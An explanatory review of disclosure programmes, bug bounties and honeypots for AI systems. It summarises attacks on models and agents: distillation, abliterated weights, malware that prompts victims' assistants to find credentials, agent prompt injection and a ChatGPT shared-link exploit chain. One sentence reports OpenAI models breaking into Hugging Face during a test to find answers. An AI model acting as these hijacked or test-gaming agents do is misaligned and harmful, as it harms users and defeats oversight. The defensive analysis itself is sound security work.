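# Vulnerability disclosure programmes, bug bounties and honeypots as defences for AI systems, and their limits against persistent attackers

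## Disclosure programmes, bounties, decoys and the attackers they face

A vulnerability disclosure programme gives outsiders a published channel and rules for reporting security flaws to an organisation. If the organisation pays for valid reports, usually according to severity, the programme is a bug bounty. A honeypot is a computer system that imitates a real one but has no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspicious. Honeypots are one kind of decoy. Another is the honeytoken, a planted piece of data, such as a fake password, that raises an alarm when somebody uses or opens it.

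Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of honeypot research, trace honeypots back to at least the 1980s, and software companies ran bounties long before commercial chatbots existed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all accept reports from outsiders. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting forms from these companies, security bodies and incident databases. It is harder for outsiders to tell how much the same companies use decoys, since a decoy works best when nobody knows about it.

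The term "flaw" covers more in AI than in ordinary software. Longpre and colleagues define flaws as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a written or implied policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A coding error on a login page qualifies. A jailbreak, an input that makes a model give output its developer meant it to refuse, also counts even though no line of code is wrong. They define an incident as an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation.

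### What there is to breach

The most valuable part of an AI system is usually the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. The best-known loss of weights was a leak rather than a break-in. In March 2023, somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model for public download, about a week after Meta had announced it for approved researchers only.

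Attackers also target training data, much of which is held by suppliers. Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models, lost data, allegedly about 4 terabytes, to the hacking group Lapsus$, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. The stolen data included personal details of Mercor's recruits. Mercor also handles data from AI developers.

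That theft contributed to a breach of the serving interface, the web pages and programming interfaces through which customers reach a model. A worker at one of Anthropic's contractors got into Claude Mythos, a cybersecurity model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations, and gave a small group of colleagues access. According to Tom's Hardware, the group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming conventions, which the Mercor theft had exposed. A rival can also exploit the interface without breaking in, through distillation, which involves sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. This extracts the model's capabilities without taking its weights. Three US agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model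 Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse. An attacker has to rely on jailbreaks to get past them in a closed model, but if the model's weights are public, anyone with the skill can edit the refusals out. Hobbyists call the result "abliterated". In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) put decoy AI servers on the internet for 84 days and logged 501 requests to download abliterated models, including a version of Google's Gemma 4.

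An LLM agent, a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a series of actions by itself, gives an attacker something else to take over. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes QUIETVAULT, a credential-stealing program that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, encountered. It checked infected machines for AI command-line tools and ran ready-made prompts that made the victim's own assistant search for configuration files. Prompt injection can achieve something similar without infecting the machine, because the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for an agent to read.

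The last item is internal research infrastructure, the machines staff use to build and test. Fireworks, which supplies AI systems and tools to other companies, suffered two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that, in the second breach, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider, used it to reach Fireworks' development machines, and accessed internal data, invoices and datasets.

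In the Mercor, Mythos and Fireworks cases, access came through a third party: a compromised open-source tool, a contractor, and a cloud host. A disclosure programme that covers only the developer's own systems does not authorise outsiders to test any of these.

### From a report to a fix

CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, set out a useful model for disclosure programmes in *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), an order to federal departments. Each department must publish which systems outsiders may test, which kinds of test it allows, where to send a report and when to expect an acknowledgement. It must accept anonymous reports and promise not to take legal action against people who act in good faith. It may ask a reporter to keep quiet, but only for a reasonably limited time.

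Suppose a student notices that an AI company's chat service shows her the titles of other customers' conversations. She reports the fault through the company's disclosure form. An analyst reproduces and prioritises it, engineers repair it, and the company replies to her. Without a form, she might give up or post a screenshot online. Longpre and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks end up on social media, partly because even experienced researchers cannot tell where to report them.

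Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means telling the affected vendors about a vulnerability first, giving them a limited time to fix it, and then publishing it. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a long-standing coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. The process involves a finder, a reporter (often the same person), a vendor, a deployer who installs the fix, and sometimes a coordinator who goes between them.

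The coordinator is useful when the student finds a universal jailbreak, one that works across many different requests, and discovers that it works on four companies' models. Companies that receive AI flaw reports do not by default pass them on to other vendors, so she must either file with each one, on forms that ask for different things, or find a coordinator to do it. Each vendor then retrains its model or adds a filter, and afterwards she publishes. If a vendor hosts its own model, it is also the deployer, and the fix reaches every user at once. If the vendor has released the weights, each person running a copy has to install the new version, and people who want to keep using the jailbreak will not install it.

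Delaying disclosure also carries risk. CERT/CC warns that a vulnerability is more likely to leak the more parties know about it and the longer they must keep it secret, and that if one person can find it, somebody else can too. Security researchers call the chance that somebody else will find it within a given period the rediscovery rate. When that rate is high, there is a stronger case for fast fixes and short embargoes.

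A bounty adds payment to the same sequence. The student reports the flaw, the company or a platform it hires judges whether the report is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the company fixes the flaw and pays her. CISA notes that payment may attract people who would never have looked otherwise, but may also bring more low-quality submissions.

Safe harbour is a promise not to take legal or account action against researchers who test in good faith within the rules. It affects which researchers are willing to look for flaws. HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other organisations, offers its clients one standard promise for conventional security testing and another for AI research, which covers probing a model's behaviour and bypassing its safety measures. Neither promise covers extortion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported at the launch of the AI version that companies adopting it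 also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service.

Those exemptions matter because a researcher can study a closed model only through an account. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) complains that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. If an automatic filter notices the student's jailbreak attempts and locks her out, a promise that covers only lawsuits would not get her back in. Under a promise that covers accounts, she tells the security team, which checks that she kept to the rules and restores her access.

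### From a touched decoy to an alarm

Security specialists classify honeypots by how much a visitor can do with them. In Bridges and colleagues' scheme, a low-interaction honeypot is almost entirely simulated. It is cheap and safe, but a skilled visitor soon recognises it as fake. A medium-interaction honeypot has some working functions, with restrictions. A high-interaction honeypot is generally a real system, so it is more convincing, but it costs more to run and poses more risk to the network around it.

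Defenders use honeypots to waste an attacker's time, learn the attacker's methods and discover breaches sooner. To detect breaches, they place the decoy inside the network and often call it a "canary". For example, an intruder who has stolen an employee's password might look around an AI company's systems, find a server whose name suggests model checkpoints, and connect to it. No employee has any reason to use that server, so any connection is suspicious. The server records the account and the time and alerts the security team, who disable the account, trace where else it has been used and close the route in.

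Honeypots are appealing because suspicious activity is easier to spot on them than in ordinary logs, which are enormous and in which hostile and harmless activity look much alike. This advantage is smaller on the open internet. Elzer and colleagues point out that legitimate scanning services constantly probe any public server, so contact with an exposed honeypot is suspicious but doesn't prove malice.

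A honeytoken works a little differently, because a thief can take it away with the stolen data. For example, a security team might leave a fake cloud password in a code repository. If an intruder copies the repository and tries the password a month later from another country, the cloud service refuses the login and alerts the team. The team then knows that somebody has read that repository and can start investigating there, but the code has already been stolen. If the thief never tries the password, the team gets no alert.

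### Four kinds of intruder

The people who test these measures differ in what they want, what they can spend and how long they will wait.

| | Goal | Budget | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | Quick gain from whatever lies open | Small; ready-made tools | Minutes or days, then the next target |
| Paid researcher | A reward, a reputation, a fix | Mostly their own time | Days or weeks; stops once the flaw is proven |
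| Insider | Money, curiosity, a grievance or another employer's orders | Little needed; access comes with the job | As long as the job lasts |
| Persistent attacker | A chosen target and a lasting foothold | Large, often a state's | Months or years; returns after eviction |

The decoy servers run by Elzer and colleagues logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses, and most of this traffic came from opportunists. Nearly four-fifths of the requests were only for information about the service and its models. A few visitors tried to install cryptocurrency miners or read stored cloud credentials. The Mythos contractor's group reportedly showed an insider's caution, keeping to harmless jobs such as building websites so that Anthropic would not notice.

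Security literature calls a persistent attacker an "advanced persistent threat", or APT. NIST, the US standards institute, defines an APT as an adversary with expertise and significant resources that pursues its aims repeatedly over an extended period and adapts to the defender's resistance. This adaptation makes it a different problem from an opportunist, who goes elsewhere when blocked. A persistent attacker studies the defence that blocked it, and may study the decoys too.

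AI agents don't fit neatly into the table, because an agent can work for any of the four types in it and makes it easier to persist. An agent can also break in without an attacker directing it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test to look for the answers, as ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports.

Dwell time, the time between an intruder's first access and its discovery, is one measure of an attacker's patience. The median across the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, according to Kutscher. It was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had got themselves hired. Intruders using the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so the record of how the intruder got in had disappeared before anyone looked for it.

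These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found. A silent compromise is a breach that produces no alarm, report or visible damage while it lasts, and the medians leave out any that are never found. The true figure for patient attackers is therefore probably worse, but nobody knows by how much. Mandiant found that attackers announced the breach themselves in 44% of ransomware cases because they wanted to be paid, a motive that spies don't have.

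### Findings, fixes and fewer breaches

Claims that these measures "work" tend to conflate three questions. Does the measure produce findings, such as valid reports or visits to a decoy? Do those findings lead to fixes, or to alarms that somebody acts on? Do breaches fall as a result?

A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next. CISA requires departments to report ten numbers on their disclosure programmes, including how many reports arrive, how many are valid, how long the open ones have waited and how quickly staff fix the flaws. Departments can use these numbers to answer the first two questions. None of the numbers counts breaches, although CISA tells departments to check whether anyone had already exploited a reported flaw.

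A company could fix every flaw that outsiders reported and still suffer as many intrusions as before, if attackers were using other flaws or no flaw at all. Exploits were the most common way in among Mandiant's 2025 cases, but they accounted for only 32% of them. Voice phishing, in which the attacker manipulates a victim by telephone, accounted for another 11%. A honeypot can likewise attract many attackers without making the network safer. The number of breaches is also an imperfect measure of security, because a company that installs better detection tools will at first discover more intrusions.

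Supporters of outside reporting argue that it makes AI systems safer because many independent testers find and close holes that a company's own staff would miss. Supporters of decoys argue that they expose intruders whom other tools overlook, because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch them. Sceptics argue that a patient, well-resourced attacker gets past both defences by using unreported flaws and avoiding the decoys.

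## The case for inviting outsiders to report flaws

The first argument for inviting outsiders is that there are many of them and they don't all think alike. A company's own testers are few, and they know how the product is supposed to behave, which can make it harder for them to notice what else it might do. Programmers call this reasoning Linus's Law, which the software developer Eric Raymond put as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) applies it to security, arguing that testers with different skills and methods are each well placed to find flaws that others overlook. The paper cites an earlier analysis of HackerOne's public programmes in which the number of bugs grew faster than the number of people enrolled.

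Some findings come from ordinary use. Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher who runs a programming school, was using ChatGPT for everyday purposes when it gave him detailed information from neither his account nor his uploads. *URGENT*, a write-up on Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's bounties, describes the case. OpenAI's programme classed the report as critical and paid $2,000. The write-up attributes the flaw to the way such systems combine text from several sources before the model answers, but this is the researcher's own interpretation.

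A small group of researchers finds many of the flaws reported through bounties, so "many eyeballs" is a slightly misleading description of how they work. On HackerOne, according to Sridhar and Ng, the top 7% of researchers account for nearly 40% of valid reports. *Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) found a similar pattern on Bugcrowd, where only 17.5% of the 31,754 people who had submitted a report had ever earned money, and the top 100 had earned 44% of the total. A bounty therefore looks more like a way to reach a few hundred very good people whom the company could not have identified in advance and probably could not have hired. Most researchers on HackerOne work part time, and 27% are full-time students.

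The second argument is that people find flaws whether or not a company invites them to, so the company should give them a lawful way to report what they find. HackerOne surveyed 1,698 of its top researchers, and nearly a quarter said they had kept a vulnerability to themselves because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble. This evidence comes from advocates, since HackerOne sells such programmes and Ng worked there, but it fits the legal incentives, because a researcher who reports to a company without a policy takes a legal risk for no reward.

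Some people who find flaws can also sell them elsewhere. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) mentions exploit brokers, who buy flaws and may resell them to people who want to use them. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, suspects that some researchers report a flaw only when the company pays better than criminals would. Sridhar and Ng use his point to explain why social media companies might receive more reports than banks, since stolen bank accounts are easier to turn into money than stolen social media logins. If Stamos is right, a bounty keeps some flaws off the black market, but only when the company offers enough.

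The third argument is that a company pays bounty hunters only when they find something, whereas it pays employees and consultants even in months when they find nothing. *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* (Walshe and Simpson) uses data collected in the winter of 2018–19 to measure what programmes cost and what they found. The average programme on HackerOne cost about $84,000 a year and received 156 valid reports, of which about 13 described critical vulnerabilities. That is roughly $540 per valid report. The paper estimates that hiring one more software engineer in London cost about $65,000 for the first year, so the average programme cost less than hiring two.

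The comparison somewhat understates the cost of bounties. As Sridhar and Ng point out, the figure includes the rewards but not the platform's subscription fees, managing the programme or the time staff spend sifting reports. Researchers also do a lot of unpaid work that doesn't appear in the company's accounts, since only 18.5% of submissions to Bugcrowd's paying programmes earned any money.

Finally, advocates expect outside reports to lead to earlier fixes. A bounty normally pays only the first person to report a given flaw, so a finder who delays may lose the reward to somebody else. This rule also puts pressure on the company to fix flaws quickly. The longer a flaw stays open, the more researchers waste effort finding it again, and Sridhar and Ng expect this to make researchers lose interest in slow companies.

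In early 2023, two researchers reported ways to take over ChatGPT accounts, according to SecurityWeek. The second, named Fathi, bypassed OpenAI's fix for the original problem and found that an attacker could still read people's conversations. He says he then helped OpenAI fix the remaining flaws. Neither researcher received a reward, because OpenAI had no bug bounty at the time. The episode supports the advocates' case for having outsiders check a company's work, and suggests that some people will report serious flaws without being paid.

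### The shared-link flaw in ChatGPT

A case from October 2026 shows how useful outside reports can be. Researchers at Parameter Labs, a security company, discovered that they could read a ChatGPT user's private conversations if the user opened a link they had prepared. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, explained the attack on his blog, based on Parameter's account.

ChatGPT users can share a conversation through a link. A shared conversation may contain a small web application, which ChatGPT displays inside a sandbox, a sealed frame meant to keep the application's code away from the user's account. To draw mathematical graphs, ChatGPT also used an outside code library, MathLive, which includes an on-screen keyboard. The keyboard ran in the main page, accepted messages from any frame, including the sealed one, and inserted any web code they contained into the main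 page. The researchers used this to create a second, unsealed frame.

ChatGPT had another defence: its pages could load scripts only from a short list of approved websites, which included YouTube. The researchers found that one of YouTube's services would return a script they had supplied, so the victim's browser accepted it as coming from an approved site. Once running, the script could fetch the victim's private data, send it to an outside server and act from the victim's account. The first version of the attack required the victim to press a preview button, but in a later one opening the link was enough, according to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026).

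OpenAI received the report through its bug bounty on 18 October and reproduced the attack. It raised the severity from P2 to P1 on 21 October, and by 26 October the web version of ChatGPT blocked the method. Parameter published its findings on 28 October. On 31 October MathLive released a version whose keyboard by default accepts messages only from its own site, so other websites that use the library benefit too.

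This is close to an ideal case for the advocates. The attack ran through code belonging to three organisations, and each part might not have looked alarming to the people responsible for it, so somebody had to try the parts together. OpenAI had a working fix eight days after the report, and the public learned the details only once it was in place.

The harm the report prevented is harder to estimate. Parameter tested the attack only between accounts it controlled and found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against real users. But an outside company would struggle to see such evidence, because the relevant logs belong to OpenAI. Nobody can know how soon someone malicious would have found the same route.

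TechRadar describes two other reports to OpenAI in 2026 that had similar results. The security company Check Point reported a flaw that could silently leak data from ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI completed the fix on 20 February. Phantom Labs found that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would run commands placed in the name of a code branch, which let the team collect tokens that gave access to users' GitHub accounts. OpenAI fixed that flaw too.

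For the shared-link flaw OpenAI paid $5,000, which Willison thought a little cheap for something so serious.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay for

OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty covers conventional flaws of the kind Parameter found. OpenAI opened it in April 2023 with rewards from $200 to $20,000, and raised the maximum for exceptional critical findings to $100,000 in March 2025. By then the programme had rewarded 209 submissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. A year later Infosecurity Magazine put the total at 409 vulnerabilities.

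The programme paid for about as many flaws in its third year as in its first two together, or roughly 17 a month instead of nine. The larger reward may have contributed to this increase, but so may the new products OpenAI launched that year, since new code brings new bugs. The two counts alone cannot separate these effects.

OpenAI raised its rewards again on 2 November 2026, days after Parameter published. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns a base reward of up to $30,000. The base for exceptional findings stays at $100,000, so the increase mostly benefits people who find serious but not exceptional flaws.

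The much larger sums in the headlines depend on bonuses. OpenAI multiplies the base reward for a high-quality report, for a flaw in a recent feature and for a researcher's record with the programme. Punto Informatico gives the first two multipliers as 1.15 and 1.30. A $100,000 finding can earn a total of $171,925, which implies that the top loyalty multiplier is also 1.15. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports another OpenAI example, in which the reward for taking over an account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. The higher figure equals $30,000 times the same three multipliers, so it assumes the maximum base and every bonus. A newcomer who sent an excellent report about an older feature would get at most about $34,500, before any loyalty bonus.

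OpenAI also promised to make up the difference on rewards it had paid in the previous 30 days. Parameter reported its flaw 15 days before the announcement, so it should qualify if the new ranges would have earned it more. The quality bonus encourages reliable demonstrations, which help engineers isolate the bug and see what an attacker could do with it, and help reviewers who face growing numbers of unreliable reports.

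A conventional bounty has no obvious place for AI flaws that involve no coding error. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for reports that pose a real risk of abuse or harm without meeting the definition of a security vulnerability. The two programmes share reviewers, who can move a report from one to the other. Its scope includes:

- text planted by a third party that hijacks a user's agent, such as ChatGPT Agent, and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information;
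- an OpenAI agent carrying out forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, or some other action that could plausibly cause material harm;
- model output that reveals proprietary information related to the model's reasoning, and other leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information;
- ways to defeat the controls on accounts, for example by evading a ban or getting past the barriers against automated use.

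General jailbreaks are outside the scope of OpenAI's programme. OpenAI may still reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and engineers could take a specific step to fix them.

OpenAI accepts reports of agent hijacking only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Ordinary software usually responds to the same input in the same way, so one demonstration is enough to prove a bug. A language model can respond differently each time, and a tester who repeats the same trick long enough may see it succeed once by luck. The threshold gives reviewers a clear test and engineers an attack they can reproduce. However, it also excludes attacks that are still practical. An attacker who sends a malicious email to 10,000 people whose agents read their mail could hijack many of those agents with a method that works one time in ten.

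Both companies handle the most dangerous jailbreaks through separate programmes that researchers must apply to join. In July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its bounty on biological risks, first tied to GPT-5.5, would become a permanent private programme covering GPT-5.6 and later models. It doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. To win, a researcher must defeat OpenAI's fixed biosafety challenge, though a partial success may earn a smaller amount.

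Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) follows much the same design and pays up to $35,000. It tests Constitutional Classifiers, which screen Claude's inputs and outputs. Anthropic gives accepted researchers a set of harmful biological questions and pays for jailbreaks that get answers to a wide range of them. The amount depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are. The programme follows earlier bounties, including a 2025 Anthropic challenge on the same classifiers.

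Anthropic's programme gives researchers free access, for authorised testing only, to a version of the model with the same classifiers as the latest public one. This should spare them account lockouts, which a promise not to sue would not prevent. Anthropic also uses the programme to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks, so even a failed jailbreak attempt yields useful information. In return, researchers sign a confidentiality agreement, as they do at OpenAI.

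These two bounties serve partly as measurements. By offering a large prize for getting past its safeguard on a fixed set of questions, a company learns roughly how hard the safeguard is to beat, provided that enough capable people try. A report of a bug in a web page gives it information only about that bug. Anthropic lists continuous assessment of its safeguards among the programme's aims. To draw the same conclusion, an outsider would need to know how many people tried, for how long and with what success, and neither programme's announcement gives those figures.

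Anthropic runs a separate programme for conventional security flaws. In March 2026 it was directing people who found such flaws to a disclosure policy and a form on HackerOne, and in May it opened a public security bounty.

| Programme | Who may take part | What it rewards | Top reward | Rewarded findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Public | Conventional security flaws | $100,000 base, about $172,000 with bonuses | 409 by March 2026 |
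| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Public | Hijacked agents, leaked proprietary information, evaded account controls | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | By application | Universal jailbreaks on a biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Not in the announcement |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | By application | Universal jailbreaks past Constitutional Classifiers | $35,000 | Not on the programme's page |

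Only the first programme, which is also the most conventional, has a public total in these sources. There is good evidence that outsiders find conventional flaws in AI products, but the case for AI-specific bounties still rests mainly on their design.

### What a higher reward buys

OpenAI's two increases raise the question of whether more money brings more or better reports. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity supplied divided by the percentage change in price. An elasticity of 1 would mean that doubling the reward doubles the number of bugs researchers report, while an elasticity of 0.2 would mean that it brings only 20% more.

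Sridhar and Ng estimated the elasticity of valid reports with respect to rewards, using more than 3,800 monthly observations of public and private programmes on HackerOne between August 2014 and January 2020. Simply comparing programmes with high and low rewards could mislead, because a company may raise its rewards when reports fall. Sridhar and Ng therefore used several statistical techniques to get closer to the causal effect, and found a median elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2. Walshe and Simpson had already found a weak link in a cruder comparison across programmes, in which the size of the average reward explained only about 5% of the variation in the number of reports.

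Sridhar and Ng conclude that researchers care a good deal about things other than money, such as reputation and job prospects. They think small companies can therefore benefit from a bounty without paying much. A company's revenue and fame made little practical difference to the number of valid reports it received. But their model explains only 40% of the variation in reports, and they had no data on how severe the flaws were or how much of each company's software was open to testing. The missing severity data matter most, since a company might be willing to pay more for the same number of reports if they described worse flaws.

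Wang and colleagues, who work at Google, studied the company's July 2024 decision to raise rewards in its main bounty programme, where they had been largely unchanged since 2013. The maximum for a flaw in the most sensitive systems (Tier 0) rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least sensitive tier stayed the same. The researchers counted 957 distinct confirmed vulnerabilities, reported by 487 people from January 2023 to December 2024. For comparison, they used two other Google programmes whose posted rewards had not changed, with 367 vulnerabilities from 199 people.

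After the reward increase, researchers reported about 13 more vulnerabilities a month in the main programme than the previous average of about 37. The comparison programmes showed no significant change. The average effect was modest for such a large rise in rewards, but it varied a lot with the kind of bug.

| Kind of vulnerability | Extra per month | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
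| All | 13 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Tier 0 (most sensitive systems) | 3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |
| High merit (exceptional reports) | 4 | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 |
| High or critical severity | 6 | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 |

The overall figure of 0.21 is close to what Sridhar and Ng found with different data and a different method. The figure for Tier 0 is more than thirty times as large. Researchers reported about six Tier 0 flaws in the 18 months before the increase, or one every three months, and 20 in the six months after it, or more than three a month. Such small numbers explain the very wide interval, and the elasticity is unlikely to be exactly 7 elsewhere. Even the bottom of the interval, though, implies that Tier 0 findings rose proportionally faster than the pay.

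The paper also tests whether the number of reports jumped in July 2024, or began to climb faster, by fitting one trend line to the months before and another to the months after. Both tests were statistically significant for Tier 0, but neither was for all vulnerabilities together. The paper suggests that this is because bugs take weeks or months to find, so a higher reward would take effect gradually, and the data covered only six months after the change.

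There are two other reasons for caution. Google launched a separate bounty for its cloud products in October 2024, and the publicity may have attracted some of the later reports. The elasticities also use the average amount Google paid per bug, which depends on the quality of the bugs as well as on the posted rewards. In the comparison programmes, this average rose by 76% although posted rewards stayed the same. Because the average reflects both Google's decision to pay more and researchers' success in finding better bugs, the simple counts of Tier 0 flaws are easier to trust.

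The extra findings came from two groups. People who had taken part before the increase found fewer bugs overall afterwards, but more Tier 0 and high-merit ones, which suggests that they moved their effort to better-paid targets. The number of newcomers hardly rose, but a small group of them was unusually productive. This matches the concentration of talent on HackerOne and Bugcrowd, and it gives a company a reason to raise its top rewards, since it is competing for the time of a few people who can choose where to work.

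Sridhar and Ng infer that money does not motivate researchers much, which would mean a company can save its money. In the Google study, Wang and colleagues suggest another explanation for the low overall elasticity. Researchers may already be finding most of the easy bugs, so extra effort on those turns up little, while more work on difficult and valuable targets is still worthwhile. In that case, a company should leave small rewards alone and increase the large ones. The rise in Tier 0 findings favours this second explanation.

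In November, OpenAI raised its rewards for medium, high and critical findings alike. If higher bounties at AI companies have the same effect as Google's, the total number of reports will grow much less than the payouts, and the benefit should appear mainly among the most serious flaws. However, although Google received more vulnerabilities of high or critical severity after its increase, their share of the total did not rise significantly. Researchers had moved towards the most sensitive systems, perhaps because Google had raised rewards most steeply for those, but this is different from finding more damaging kinds of attack.

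### Open programmes and invited testers

A company also has to decide whether anyone may take part. Sridhar and Ng report that public programmes on HackerOne engage 3.5 times as many researchers as private ones, but receive around ten times as many invalid reports. When HackerOne last published figures, 79% of its programmes were private.

Zrahia and colleagues compared private and public programmes using Bugcrowd's complete records from 2012 to mid-2021, which cover more than 480,000 submissions. On average, submissions to private programmes were more likely to be unique discoveries and less likely to be rejected or to duplicate earlier reports. Part of the reason is that companies invite people with good records, who would presumably do good work in public programmes too.

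One study compared changes in activity at 86 programmes that started as private and later opened to everyone with changes over the same period at programmes that had not switched. Opening a programme brought a burst of new participants and submissions. The burst faded faster than interest in other public programmes did, but activity remained above its earlier private level. Programmes that opened later in their lives gained more.

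This is probably because a fixed group of testers runs out of ideas. Private programmes on Bugcrowd became less active over time, and Sridhar and Ng found that programmes on HackerOne received fewer valid reports as they aged. They suggest that a company can offset this by opening more of its software to testing. OpenAI's bonus for flaws in recent features encourages researchers to test those features, and AI companies release new models often enough to keep giving researchers something new to test.

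The biological bounties are a harder case because OpenAI and Anthropic have good reason to restrict them. Successful entries contain dangerous information, and publishing the questions would be a hazard. The Bugcrowd results suggest that restricting entry will produce better reports at first and fewer of them later, unless the companies keep admitting new people. Both accept applications on a rolling basis, which should help, but a researcher who would try a different approach still has to apply and be chosen.

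## The case for decoys and planted traps

A bounty prevents a breach only if an honest person finds the flaw before an attacker uses it. Decoys are for when nobody does, or when the intruder has a stolen password and needs no flaw. Their supporters say that decoys raise few alarms and that nearly all of them are worth investigating. They also say that decoys shift the advantage from the attacker to the defender, because an intruder exploring a network has to avoid every decoy to stay undetected.

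An example shows why the number of alarms matters. Suppose a company's computers produce 10 million log entries a day, and an intruder is responsible for ten of them. A detection tool that flags 99% of hostile entries and only 0.1% of harmless ones will still raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, so an analyst who opens one alarm at random has about a one in a thousand chance of finding the intruder. Now suppose the company also runs a decoy server, and employees connect to it twice a month by mistyping an address or running an inventory scan. If the intruder connects to it once, the analyst has three alarms to check that month, and one of them is real.

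Bridges and colleagues describe another benefit, which doesn't require contact with a decoy. An intruder who suspects that some machines are fake has a reason to check each one before using a valuable or secret technique on it, and may first try less valuable, well-known attacks, which ordinary security tools are best at stopping. This is an expectation about how attackers behave, not a measurement.

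### How many decoys a network needs

Take a network with 50 real machines and 50 decoys, and an intruder who cannot tell them apart and probes five different machines at random. The first is real with probability 50/100. If it is, 49 of the remaining 99 machines are real, and so on. The chance of missing every decoy is

50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 × 47/97 × 46/96 ≈ 0.028,

or about 2.8%. The defender therefore gets an alarm about 97% of the time.

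Few companies would run as many decoys as real machines. The same calculation with fewer decoys gives the intruder better odds:

| Decoys among 50 real machines | Misses all after 1 probe | After 5 probes | After 10 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 61% | 35% |
| 10 | 83% | 39% | 14% |
| 50 | 50% | 2.8% | 0.06% |

Even five decoys are more likely than not to catch an intruder who looks around for long enough. But this calculation assumes that the intruder picks servers at random. An intruder who has read the engineers' notes and goes straight to a known real server will miss the decoys, however many the company has.

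Many intruders will fall somewhere between these extremes. If an intruder recognises and avoids 40 of the 50 decoys, only the other ten can catch him, and his chance of getting through five probes rises from 2.8% to 39%. The argument's strength therefore depends on how much intruders wander and how well they spot fakes. Researchers have tested this with human red teams, people hired to play the attacker.

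Language models may lower the cost of decoys. Cisco Talos' *AI powered honeypots turning the tables on malicious AI agents* describes a simple design with three parts: a program that waits for connections, a fake vulnerability that appears to let the visitor in, and a language model that answers the visitor's commands. Bridges and colleagues say the hope is to get the realism of a high-interaction honeypot at the cost and risk of a simpler one. They also warn that language models don't remove some of the signs that give honeypots away. For example, many honeypots run a combination of services that no real machine would have, or keep the default settings of the open-source software they use.

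### Fake model servers

The simplest decoy for an AI system is a server that appears to run a model. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machines, requires no password by default. Elzer and colleagues put decoy servers online that ran an imitation of it called Ollure. Ollure has no model behind it, so it imitates one by working out simple sums, repeating phrases on request, and waiting about 53 seconds when a visitor asks for a model that a real server would first have to load.

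Ollure recorded whoever came across its four servers on the open internet between 29 June and 20 September 2026, with nobody assigned to play the attacker. Nearly four-fifths of the interactions were requests for information. Another 19% sent a prompt or similar input, mostly something trivial such as a multiplication, a word to repeat or reverse, or a greeting. Elzer and colleagues think these trivial inputs were probably tests of whether the server worked and which model it ran. If so, about 94% of the traffic was scanning or testing.

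Other people who run decoys have seen the same pattern. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) reports finding that question repeatedly in his honeypot logs. He thinks the visitors are looking for open models they can use, not necessarily exploit. *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (Security Boulevard, 2026) reports that GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, logged 91,403 sessions on its fake Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026, mostly from two campaigns. Attackers tried more than 70 models, hoping to find a badly configured server that would give them access to somebody else's paid account.

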